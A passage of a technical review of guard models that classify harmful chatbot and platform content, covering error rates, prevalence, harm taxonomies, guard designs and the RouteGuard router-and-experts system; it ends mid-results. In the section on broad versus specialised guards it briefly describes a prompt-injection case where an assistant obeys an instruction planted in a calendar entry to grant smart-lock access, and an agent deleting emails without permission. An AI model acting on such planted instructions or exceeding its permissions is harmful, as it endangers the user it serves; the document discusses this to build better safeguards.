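# Guard models for many kinds of harmful content: choosing, training and measuring what they miss

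## What a guard model does and how its errors are counted

A guard model, or guard for short, is a classifier that decides whether a piece of content breaks a content policy. The content may be a post on a social platform, an image, a request typed into a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply. A policy usually names many harm categories, such as self-harm, hate speech or help with weapons, and most guards cover the whole list (the taxonomy) at once. All guards mistakenly flag some harmless content and let some harmful content through. The misses are hard to count because nobody checks most of the content a guard passes. The miss rate also depends on what the number of misses is divided by, so the same number can look alarming or trivial.

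### Where a guard sits

On a social platform, the guard scores posts and the platform decides what to do with the scores. Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice-president of integrity, wrote in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the company's systems removed a post automatically only when their confidence that it was hate speech was high. When confidence was lower, the systems could show the post to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer.

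*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) separates prompt moderation, which checks whether the user's request is unsafe, from response moderation, which checks whether the reply is unsafe given the request. A guard that checks only requests can't catch an unsafe reply to a request it has passed. Response moderation can also fail if the guard judges the request instead of the reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports this error in a guard trained on conventionally structured data. The guard correctly handled only 13.9% of matched pairs of safe and unsafe replies.

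OpenAI's developer guide to its moderation service describes a typical set-up. A single call returns the chatbot's reply along with separate scores for the request and the reply, across 13 harm categories. The chatbot writes its reply whatever the scores are, so the developer's application has to check the scores before showing the reply. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. Even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing it refuses to help with.

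Some guards never block anything. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one for teams that review logged conversations. It flags conversations for a reviewer to read, so probably nobody reads a harmful conversation that it misses.

### How language models became guards

Stepanov and Smechov (2026), in *Opir*, trace the field back to classifiers trained on social media comments, especially the Perspective API from Google's Jigsaw unit, which scores comments for toxicity. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe an OpenAI classifier that covered a broader range of content. It was built from a small GPT language model and scored content in eight categories, including sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI gave developers free access to classifiers of this kind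 in August 2022, as it announced in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022).

Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that such tools were a poor fit for chatbots, because none distinguished between what a user asks and what an AI answers, and each enforced one fixed policy. They instead fine-tuned a general language model, the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, as a classifier. They trained it on about three quarters of their 13,997 labelled pairs of prompts and responses.

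Llama Guard's input has four parts: an instruction saying whether to judge the user or the assistant, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", it lists the violated categories on a second line. The probability the model assigns to that first word also serves as a score. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The same model can correctly label the request safe and the response unsafe because only the instruction changes.

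A developer could now change the policy by editing the list. With OpenAI's categories in its input and no extra training, Llama Guard performed nearly as well as OpenAI's own classifier on OpenAI's test set. Many later guards follow the same template, including Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. But Iris Content Guard, from late 2026, goes back to a built-in policy to save computation. It returns 14 category scores without reading a policy or writing any text.

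### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

A guard usually produces a score first, and a threshold turns that score into a decision to flag or pass the item. Comparing the decision with the correct label gives one of four outcomes. A harmful item is a true positive (TP) if the guard flags it and a false negative (FN), or miss, if the guard passes it. A harmless item is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, if flagged and a true negative (TN) if passed. The usual error rates are all ratios calculated from the counts of these four outcomes.

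| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (detection rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of harmful items that the guard flags |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN), or 1 − recall | Share of harmful items that the guard lets through |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless items that the guard flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged items that are in fact harmful |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all items | Share of all content that is harmful |
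| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | Share of passed items that are in fact harmful |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Macro F1 | Sum of the categories' F1 scores / number of categories | Plain average of F1 over categories |

Many papers write "false-positive rate" for the false-alarm rate.

Recall looks only at harmful items and the false-alarm rate only at harmless ones, so neither depends on how common harm is. (They can still change between a test set and real traffic if the content itself is different.) Precision and the false omission rate mix harmful and harmless items, so they move with prevalence even when the guard stays exactly the same. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the relation for precision. Writing p for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false-alarm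 rate:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

The false omission rate follows in the same way:

false omission rate = p(1 − R) / (p(1 − R) + (1 − p)(1 − F))

### A million messages

Suppose a platform handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its guard has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would look very good on most benchmarks. The guard catches 950 harmful messages and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, raising 9,990 false alarms. If harmful messages were ten times rarer, the same guard would catch 95 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms.

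| | Prevalence 1 in 1,000 | Prevalence 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 100 |
| Caught | 950 | 95 |
| Missed | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful share of passed messages | about 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 198,000 |

At the higher prevalence, more than nine in ten flags are wrong. At the lower prevalence, a reviewer would read over a hundred flagged messages for each harmful one. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.1% in the left-hand column and 0.01% in the right-hand column, roughly equal to the prevalence in each.

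Real guards show the same effect. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran several guards on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users of language models. The smaller version of Llama Guard 3, a successor to the original Llama Guard, flagged 17.9% of the prompts, and only 7.8% of those flags were correct. For the larger version, 13.6% of flags were correct. Human annotators judged each guard against its own policy, so a mismatch between policies doesn't explain why so few flags were correct.

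Results for HerBERT-PL-Guard, a Polish guard model, show how prevalence affects precision. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested it on a benchmark in which 43.7% of the items are harmful. Its false-alarm rate was 7.0%, and the published scores imply a precision of about 89%. On the 3,000 real prompts, only a few percent of which were harmful, its precision was 31.6%, even though it raised false alarms on a smaller share of the content. The two tests used different labelling rules, which may account for part of the gap, but the formula predicts a drop of this kind.

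### What "residual failure rate" can mean

People often want one number for how much harm still gets past a guard once it is trained and its threshold is set. In the first column of the example, the guard misses 50 harmful messages. The residual failure rate is 5% if we divide by the 1,000 harmful messages, or about 0.005% if we divide by the 989,060 messages that passed. If the messages are public posts, the platform may care more about how often the missed posts are viewed, in which case one widely shared miss can outweigh the other 49.

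A guard can have poor recall and still have a low false omission rate, which is the share of passed messages that are harmful. On traffic where 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, a much worse guard with a recall of only 50% misses 50 of the 100 harmful messages, yet only about 1 passed message in 20,000 is harmful. A 95% guard on the busier traffic has the same false omission rate. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about detection from a vendor who reports only that 99.995% of passed content is clean. With no guard at all, 99.99% of messages on the quieter traffic would still be clean.

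Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, has the same weakness. In the first column, a guard that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, while the guard with 95% recall is 99.0% accurate. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their human annotators, because undesired content was so rare that true negatives could make agreement arbitrarily high.

A 2021 public dispute over Facebook was largely about denominators. Rosen reported that, of the hate speech Facebook removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user reported it, and that hate speech made up about 0.05% of content views. According to a summary on OODA Loop, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Facebook's AI removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech. All three figures can be true. The 97% is a share of removed content, so it excludes missed posts, and Rosen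 himself wrote that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The 0.05% measures what users saw, but it can't be converted to a miss rate without knowing how much hate speech there was to begin with. The 3% to 5% is closest to a recall, but it covers only automated removal, leaving out human review and reduced distribution, which Rosen argued should count.

Precision also takes much less work to measure than recall, because annotators only need to read what the guard flagged. Wróbel and colleagues read only the prompts that at least one guard had flagged, and they say they therefore cannot report recall. Their published false-positive rates match wrong flags divided by all 3,000 prompts, not by the harmless ones, but the difference is small because so few of the prompts were harmful.

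### What F1 hides

F1 is the main score most often reported for guards. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two, and a guard can't score well by flagging everything or almost nothing, at least when harm is rare. But F1 depends on prevalence because precision does. The guard in the worked example has an F1 of 0.16 at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, but would score 0.97 on a test set that is half harmful.

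F1 also describes a guard at a single threshold. Ovalle and colleagues compared their own guard with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge. On harmful requests the two were nearly tied, at 88.8% and 88.5% F1. When the researchers set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe requests, their guard caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek's model caught 46.6%. The benchmark was the researchers' own, so it may overstate the gap, but the result shows that a near tie in F1 doesn't guarantee similar miss rates under a fixed limit on false alarms.

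Micro F1 pools the counts from all categories before computing a single score, so common categories dominate it. Górski and colleagues worked with a set of Polish prompts in which 97% of the items fall under "crime". A program that labels every item "crime" gets a micro F1 of 0.910 on their test split. Its macro F1, the average of the five categories' F1 scores, would be only about 0.2, because it scores zero on the other four categories. But the same set contains just four vulgar items, so a couple of mistakes on those can visibly shift macro F1.

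### Rare harms and subtle harms

Rare harms seldom turn up, and subtle harms are hard to recognise. The two need different measurements, though people often group them together as "hard cases".

Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. A random sample of 100,000 prompts would therefore contain about 40 examples of self-harm and 17 of hateful threats. Even if a guard caught all 17, its long-run miss rate could be well above zero, because 17 cases are too few to estimate it precisely. Because random sampling turns up so few examples, testers have to search for them or write them. For their annotator audits, Markov and colleagues picked 10 items per category that annotators had labelled as violations and 10 that the model scored above 50%.

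Hate speech was the most common harm in the Bielik Guard data, with 988 of 6,885 texts, yet both versions of the guard had their lowest F1 on it, at 0.63 and 0.67. Self-harm, with fewer texts, reached about 0.88. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that hate speech is harder because judging it is subjective and depends on context. For example, OpenAI's taxonomy counts a hateful statement as a violation, but not a quotation of that statement in order to comment on it. More random examples help little with such a category if the labels are in doubt. A useful test needs harmless items that closely resemble the harmful ones, and annotators with enough context to tell them apart.

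Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tried to measure the effect of subtlety directly. He tested a commercial text-safety service on 2,332 messages written by language models. About half were harmful, and he specified whether each of those should be overt or "subtle and polite". The service caught 93.6% of the overt cases and 88.2% of the subtle ones. Recall varied much more with who was speaking. It was 95.1% on messages from perpetrators and 63.6% on third-party reports of ongoing harm, though he sent those reports without the special settings the service offers for them. A company the vendor had engaged paid for the study, and synthetic messages may be easier to classify than human ones, so the absolute figures could be optimistic.

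A harm can be both rare and subtle, such as a politely worded threat against a minority. A tester who collects a thousand overt threats can precisely measure recall on overt threats, but still won't know how many polite ones the guard model misses.

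## Building one guard that covers many harm categories

Anyone building a broad guard has to decide which harms to list and how to define them. They also have to choose the form of the guard's answer, since one model must judge each message against a dozen or more categories. That form affects how fast the guard runs, how easily an operator can add a category later, and which mistakes are likely.

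### What the published lists cover

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe *ShieldGemma*, a family of Google guard models that target four harm types: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. They also defined violence and obscenity as categories and trained on them, but their test set had only 70 examples of violence and 40 of obscenity, and they reported results only for the four main types. These categories are broad. "Dangerous content" includes promoting terrorism, building explosives and giving instructions for suicide, so a reviewer who sees only that label doesn't know whether to direct the sender to a crisis line or call the police.

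Llama Guard 3 and 4 use 14 categories. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, thirteen come from a standard hazard list by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The fourteenth covers abuse of code interpreters, the tools that let a chatbot run programs. OpenAI's 13 moderation labels form six families: harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Each family has one or two narrower labels for cases such as threats or sexual content involving minors.

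The same content can land in quite different places:

| Content | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for suicide | Dangerous content | Suicide and self-harm | self-harm/instructions |
| Making an illegal firearm | Dangerous content | Non-violent crimes | illicit/violent |
| A threat against one person | Harassment | Non-violent crimes | harassment/threatening |
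| A gory description of an injury | Violence | No category | violence/graphic |
| Swearing at nobody in particular | Obscenity and profanity | No category | No category |
| A private person's bank details | No category | Privacy | No category |
| A false voting date | No category | Elections | No category |

Even one company's documents can define the same category differently. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives developers category descriptions to paste into Llama Guard 4's prompt. Its description of non-violent crimes lists financial, property, drug, weapons and cyber crimes. The model card, in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, also lists threats and intimidation. A developer who copies the shorter description gives the guard a policy that doesn't mention threats. The guard may still flag them because of its training, but the developer would have to test that.

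A guard can list a category and still detect it poorly. Meta warns in its model card that judging defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date facts, and recommends more complex systems for operators who care a lot about those harms. On Meta's own test of English chatbot replies, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. Those figures are averages over 13 equally weighted categories, so the guard may do much worse on some of them.

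OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision–recall curve for each label. This measure summarises the trade-off between precision and recall across all thresholds, and 1 is perfect. The scores range from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment. In all six families of labels, the narrower labels score lower than the broad one. The measure tends to fall when positive examples are rarer, so these results don't prove that narrow categories are harder to recognise. The figures date from the model's release in September 2024.

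A category may also cover only some kinds of input. Seven of OpenAI's 13 labels, including all those for hate, harassment and illicit acts, work only on text. If a developer submits an image without text, the service returns a score of 0 for each of these labels because the model didn't check for them. An operator who logs those zeros as clean results will undercount harm. The response includes a field that shows which inputs each score applies to.

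### Fine distinctions and overlaps

At the other extreme from ShieldGemma, Stepanov and Smechov built their Opir guards around 996 labels: 16 top-level categories, 126 below them and 854 at the finest level. The detail is uneven, with 177 of the finest labels covering biological, medical and environmental harm and only 30 covering violence and physical harm. The list also includes 24 fine labels for safe content, such as general medical information and speech that argues against hate, which give the model examples of harmless text on sensitive subjects.

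Fine-grained labels help an operator send cases to the right team and see which kind of harm is growing. But somebody has to decide where each category ends, and there are no natural boundaries. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues at Mistral (2026) made one taxonomy for training a guard and another for testing it. The training taxonomy had 15 fine categories related to hate, while the test taxonomy covered the same area with four. Crime was one group in the training taxonomy and three in the test taxonomy.

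Harm categories overlap. To separate hate from harassment, OpenAI classifies abuse based on traits such as race or religion as hate, and hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, as harassment. Other builders let an item have several labels. In the ShieldGemma test data, annotators marked 141 examples with more than one harm.

When categories overlap, their individual scores are hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4, prompted with their policies, also flagged 76% of hate speech examples as harassment, and they concluded that it was weak at telling harms apart. Some of those flags may be defensible, since a slur shouted at one person seems to fit both definitions. But their category-level test treats every item outside the category under test as harmless, so a harassment flag on a hate speech example counted as an error unless the annotators had marked both.

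### A written verdict followed by category codes

The message "How much is a fatal dose?" is useful for comparing output designs. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the disputed cases in its error analysis. The benchmark's annotators had labelled it safe, but the sender could be suicidal, planning to poison someone, writing a novel, or worried about a child who has swallowed pills.

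Llama Guard might answer "safe", or it might answer "unsafe" with one or more category codes, such as "S11" for self-harm and "S1" for violent crimes. During fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the text of the correct answer, which comes from the labels.

Because the guard's only score comes from the first word it writes, a developer who wants to be especially cautious about self-harm can't lower the threshold for that category alone. When the guard writes "safe", the developer can't see whether self-harm was a close call. Qwen3Guard makes the verdict slightly less coarse by adding a third option, "controversial", for content that could be safe or unsafe depending on the policy.

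Adding a category may take only one more line in the prompt. Inan and colleagues found that also putting examples in the prompt raised Llama Guard's score above that of OpenAI's moderation service on OpenAI's own test set. They also found that fine-tuning Llama Guard on a new policy needed less data and worked better than training a guard for that policy from scratch.

A guard may apply an unfamiliar list of harm categories badly. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave several models unsafe content along with category lists from other organisations. Llama Guard 4 named the right category for 25% of the items in Aegis 2.0, a dataset from Nvidia, and for 70% of those in OpenAI's set. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, was right for 63% and 88% respectively.

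Writing text is also slow, because the model runs again for every token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. When Zaratiana and colleagues timed guards on the same graphics processor, Qwen3Guard, with eight billion parameters, took 426 milliseconds to judge a 64-token message. The largest ShieldGemma, with 27 billion, took only 85 milliseconds because it writes a single word.

### A separate score for each category

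GLiGuard, the guard that Zaratiana and colleagues built, has 0.3 billion parameters and writes nothing. Its input begins with the names of the categories, each with a marker in front, and ends with the message. The model is an encoder: it processes the whole input in one pass, and every token can influence how the model represents every other token. After the pass, the model has a list of numbers at each marker that reflects both the category name and the message. A small network, shared by all the categories, converts each list into a single score s, and a standard formula converts the score for category i into a probability:

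pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−sᵢ))

The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so a message can score high on several categories. Training penalises the error on each category separately. With yᵢ equal to 1 if the category applies and 0 if it doesn't, the penalty is:

−[yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

For "How much is a fatal dose?", this design can return a high score for self-harm, a moderate one for violence and low ones elsewhere, and the operator can set a different threshold for each. GLiGuard labeled the question as violence. The training data may explain such odd choices. Zaratiana and colleagues had GPT-4.1 pick one of 14 harm categories for each unsafe example, so no training example was labeled with two harms, though the design allows it.

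The way GLiGuard combines its scores can also cause false alarms. "Benign" is one of the labels, and the guard reports every label with a probability of at least 0.5, or the most probable label if none reaches 0.5. A message can therefore get a harm label even when every harm has a probability below 0.5, as long as one of them is more probable than "benign".

GLiGuard also decides separately whether a message is safe or unsafe. By default, it flags the message if that decision is "unsafe" or if it detects any harm category. This rule can only raise recall, but it also causes more false alarms. It raised F1 from 95.8% to 99.0% on prompts from HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, but lowered F1 from 73.0% to 69.0% on OpenAI's test set, which has more borderline content.

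A guard's false alarms add up as it covers more categories. If each of 14 categories wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and the errors were independent, the guard would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%, of harmless messages. Real errors tend to fall on the same messages, so the total would probably be lower. Even so, an operator can't judge the guard's overall false-alarm rate by checking each category separately.

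Opir works in a similar way and accepts new category names at run time, so an operator can try out a category by writing a few words. During training, Stepanov and Smechov randomly removed and added labels so that the model wouldn't depend on a fixed list. Its largest version still averaged only 54% accuracy at naming categories across 17 tests, against 40% for GLiGuard. Some of the tests came from datasets that had also supplied training examples for Opir, which probably helped it. Each label also takes up room in the input, so an operator would normally supply a short list, not all 996.

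Encoder guards are faster than generative ones, but estimates of how much faster vary. With 1,024-token inputs, Zaratiana and colleagues measured 73 milliseconds for GLiGuard and 486 for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, a nearly sevenfold difference. Stepanov and Smechov ran the generative guards on vLLM, software for serving language models quickly, and found only about a threefold difference, with GLiGuard taking 29 milliseconds and Qwen3Guard 91. They also write that all four of their Opir models are at least ten times faster than Nvidia's Nemotron guard, but in their own measurements only the smallest is. The largest took 26 milliseconds, compared with 98 for Nemotron.

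### One yes-or-no question per policy

ShieldGemma takes a prompt containing a single policy and the question of whether the message violates it, then computes a score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". To get one overall verdict, Zeng and colleagues ran the guard on each policy and took the highest score.

Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter guard from the French company Mistral, extends this to any question an operator cares to write. The input consists of an instruction that describes the context and how strict to be, a yes-or-no question, and the text or image to judge. The model computes a raw score z for each of the two possible answers, and the final score is:

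s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

An operator could ask the guard whether the message "How much is a fatal dose?" is a request for a method of self-harm, and then whether it is a request for help with poisoning someone. The guard gives a separate score for each question. If the operator never asks about poisoning, the guard produces no score for it.

The training signal is the correct "yes" or "no". Calvi and colleagues converted many datasets with incompatible labels into about 54.1 million examples in this format. They paired the same harmful text with different questions, so a violent post would get "yes" for a question about violence and "no" for one about a harm it didn't contain. They also had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one policy but not a closely related one. A model that had only learned to recognise dangerous-sounding text would get many of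 these pairs wrong.

They then tested the guard on categories with different names and boundaries from those in training. For example, a text about a kidnapping should get "no" when the question is about deliberate physical harm. On their validation set, the results at different stages were:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
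| Final merged model | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

The final model blends the parameters of the first two versions and a general-purpose model. It has the highest F1 of the three versions, but it misses 14.3% of harmful content, against 5.0% for the second version. An operator who cared mostly about misses might prefer the second version, or a lower threshold. The generated data also lowered F1 on Aegis 2.0 from 88.5% to 87.1%, a small example of training for one purpose interfering with another when both share parameters.

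Adding a category takes one well-written question and, as Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* stresses, no retraining. However, the computation needed to run the guard grows with the number of questions. Shieldstral fits on one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and produces each answer in a single pass, but checking 14 policies separately takes 14 passes. More questions also give the guard more chances to raise a false alarm, just as more categories do for an encoder.

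### Reasoning from the operator's written policy

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two reasoning models trained to reason in writing from whatever policy they receive before they label content. The training did not directly reward or penalize the wording of that reasoning.

This design lets the operator write a rule for the ambiguous case. A service for nurses could allow questions about lethal doses unless the sender mentions an intention to harm someone. A mental health service could flag all such questions for urgent review. Given "How much is a fatal dose?", the model would reason about the service's rule and then produce a label, which should differ between the two services. Shieldstral's instruction field can also hold a definition, but Shieldstral answers without first working through exceptions.

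Adding a category means writing another piece of policy. This flexibility seems to help with unfamiliar categories. On Mistral's test of new policies, the smaller of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 94.1% F1, compared with 91.3% for Shieldstral. Calvi and colleagues attribute the higher score to the model's reasoning, the detailed policy in each prompt and the model being larger than Shieldstral, but they didn't test these separately. The two models tied at 84.9% on their standard text benchmarks.

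Applying several policies at once is harder. OpenAI gave its models multiple policies and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every one right. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of items and the smaller one on 43.6%, while GPT-5, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models at the time, reached 43.2%. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these figures suggest, because one mistake makes the whole item count as wrong. If errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each policy with ten policies, or about 86% with five.

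Reasoning makes gpt-oss-safeguard slow and expensive to run. OpenAI says that for its internal version it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to examine, and sometimes runs the check in the background while the user carries on. The reasoning model never checks harmful content that the small classifiers don't select. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks.

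The model's written reasoning can also mislead reviewers. OpenAI warns that it may contain invented content, including text that doesn't match the policy the model was asked to apply. A reviewer who wants to know why the model flagged a message should compare its reasoning with that policy.

### Harms that no category names

Every list of harm categories leaves something out, and new harms appear after the list is finished. Some lists include a catch-all, such as "other" in GLiGuard and "other or uncertain" in Opir, but Llama Guard's standard list doesn't. If a message contains a harm that isn't on the list, the guard can call the message safe or give it the code for a different harm. The wrong code still gets the message flagged, but it distorts the operator's count of each kind of harm.

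Yu and colleagues trained ProGuard, a guard for text and images, to detect when a harm fits none of the listed categories and to suggest a name for it. During training, they randomly removed categories from the list in the prompt, so the right one was sometimes missing. The model earned half of the category reward for correctly judging whether the harm was on the list. It could earn the rest by choosing the right category or, if that category was missing, by suggesting a name close in meaning to it.

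For the test, they removed half of the categories from each of seven lists and showed the models unsafe content. In the first stage, a model had to decide whether any remaining category fitted. In the second, it had to name the missing harm, and a program scored the name from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a set of synonyms. Names that weren't similar enough got nothing. The averages over the seven lists are:

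| Model | Noticing an unlisted harm (F1) | Naming it (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| ProGuard, 7 billion parameters | 62 | 21 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 | 13 |

The two general-purpose models tended to force content into one of the remaining categories. ProGuard did so less often, but its lead is less impressive than it looks. Its F1 scores on the individual lists were between 57 and 68, and a program that always answered "none of these" would score about 67 if half of the test items were unlisted harms and F1 treated those as the positive class.

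The naming scores also favour ProGuard, because it was trained to score well on the same formula. Gemini still beat it on two of the seven lists, including OpenAI's. The formula seems to track meaning reasonably well, since human experts who compared pairs of suggested names agreed with its ranking more than 80% of the time.

The removed categories were also familiar harms, such as fraud or self-harm, which probably appeared many times in the underlying model's training data. And because all the test content was unsafe, the experiment can't show how often a guard would label a truly new harm as safe.

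## Choosing between one broad guard and several specialised ones

When a new kind of harm appears, an operator can extend the existing broad guard to cover it or train a separate guard for it. The operator faces the same choice for every harm category at the start of a project. An operator with several specialised guards can run all of them on every message, or use a classifier called a router to choose which guards check each message.

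### What categories gain from sharing a model

A category with few examples can benefit from data on related ones. A guard that has learned to recognise slurs and insults from thousands of hateful posts needs fewer examples to learn to recognise hateful threats. *Reinforcement Guided Multi-Task Learning Framework for Low-Resource Stereotype Detection* (2022) applies this idea to stereotypes, for which there is little labelled data. Its model has layers that all tasks share and a small output layer, or head, for each task. The shared layers learn from the related tasks first, which gives the model a better starting point for learning stereotypes.

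Markov and colleagues built OpenAI's classifier in a similar way, using one language model with a separate head for each of eight categories. They found that separate heads avoided interference between categories better than a single output network that produced all eight scores, and needed fewer parameters. A builder can therefore reduce interference without training eight guards.

With a broad guard, the operator also has only one model to host, update and test. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* argues for broad guards, using the example of Granite Guardian, a family of guards covering social bias, abusive language, attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules, and invented facts. These guards took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets assembled by European Commission researchers. IBM also says they can match specialised detectors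 of invented facts, but gives no figures for that comparison. But IBM has also released small filters that cover only hateful, abusive and profane language, for users who need a lighter model.

Some items belong to several categories at once. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a user asks an AI assistant to look up a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give someone permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the assistant follows it. The annotators labelled this as an agent-safety violation, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour. A broad guard can use all the evidence together. Three specialised guards would each read the same text, but if the case is borderline for each, it could fall below all three thresholds.

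### Why categories can get in each other's way

Training a guard to detect one harm better can also make it worse at detecting another, because both depend on the same parameters. Mo and colleagues call this task interference. They give the example of an AI agent that deletes emails without permission, which breaks agent-safety rules even though the text may contain nothing that a guard trained on hate speech and violence would flag. The two kinds of harm need different decision boundaries, and a single model may learn a poor compromise between them.

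Guards that read a written policy can become less accurate when the input contains too many rules. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy" when developers put additional policies in one prompt. It suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can give reasonable answers with about 10,000. In *DynaGuard* (2025), the accuracy of Qwen3, a general-purpose model, fell as policies grew from a single rule to more than 40.

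Training guards for long policies seems to help. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports 88.4% accuracy for an eight-billion-parameter guard on policies with 51 to 100 rules, though it identified the exact set of broken rules in only 77.2% of cases. The test examples differed between policy lengths, so longer policies may still reduce accuracy.

An operator can reduce this crowding without new training by calling the same guard several times with shorter policies. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark run on ten general-purpose models and five guards, found gains from judging each rule separately. But the models were especially unreliable when rules depended on one another. If one rule bans medical advice and another makes an exception for emergencies, an operator who judges them separately needs a further step to combine the answers correctly.

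### A router and five experts

To test whether specialised guards avoid task interference, Mo and colleagues first built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets, which they relabelled using 15 harm categories. About half of the conversations (16,423) are unsafe, and 35% of those fall under more than one category.

Three language models from different companies labelled every conversation. If all three agreed on whether it was unsafe and on the categories, the researchers kept that label. Human annotators decided the other 12,327 cases. Mo and colleagues describe the benchmark as human-annotated, although people decided only 38% of the labels, presumably including most of the hard ones.

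The researchers then built RouteGuard, which has a router and five specialised guards that they call experts. Each expert covers its own group of categories:

| Expert | Categories |
|---|---|
| Agent safety | Agent safety |
| Cybersecurity | Cyberattacks, copyright violations, sensitive information |
| Physical harm | Physical harm, weapons and drugs; self-harm; mental health crises; animal abuse; child abuse |
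| Non-violent misconduct | Non-violent unethical behaviour |
| Social risks | Hate speech, discrimination and harassment; controversial topics; misinformation; sexual content |

Let V* be the set of categories that truly apply to a conversation x, and let Dᵢ be the categories that expert i covers. The correct answer for expert i is the overlap between the two:

oᵢ = V* ∩ Dᵢ, or "none" if there is no overlap

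The expert is a language model that writes its answer one token at a time. Training lowers the following penalty, in which oᵢ,ₖ is the k-th token of the correct answer:

Lᵢ = −Σₖ log P(oᵢ,ₖ | x, oᵢ,₁, …, oᵢ,ₖ₋₁)

Each expert also trains on violations that belong to other experts, for which the correct answer is "none". The router's correct answer is the set of experts with something to find:

R*(x) = {i : V* ∩ Dᵢ ≠ ∅}

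For a safe conversation this set is empty, and no expert reads it. Otherwise, the system combines the answers of all the experts that the router actually selected, R(x). Writing Eᵢ(x) for the answer of expert i:

V(x) = the union of Eᵢ(x) over all i in R(x)

For the smart-lock conversation, the router should select the agent-safety, cybersecurity and non-violent misconduct experts. If it leaves out the cybersecurity expert, the other two can still flag the conversation, but the system won't report a cyberattack. If it selects no experts, the conversation passes as safe, however good the experts are.

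All five experts are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters. The router is also a Qwen3Guard model and comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

### What RouteGuard gained

Mo and colleagues held out two of the nine datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, to test how the guards cope with unfamiliar sources. They used 80% of the remaining data for training and 20% for a test on familiar sources. They also fine-tuned several ordinary guards on the same training data. The most informative results, in percent, are:

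| Test and guard | Safe or unsafe (F1) | Categories (macro F1) | Categories (micro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources: Qwen3Guard 8B, single model | 91.26 | 70.54 | 71.84 |
| Familiar sources: RouteGuard 8B | 91.48 | 70.99 | 72.21 |
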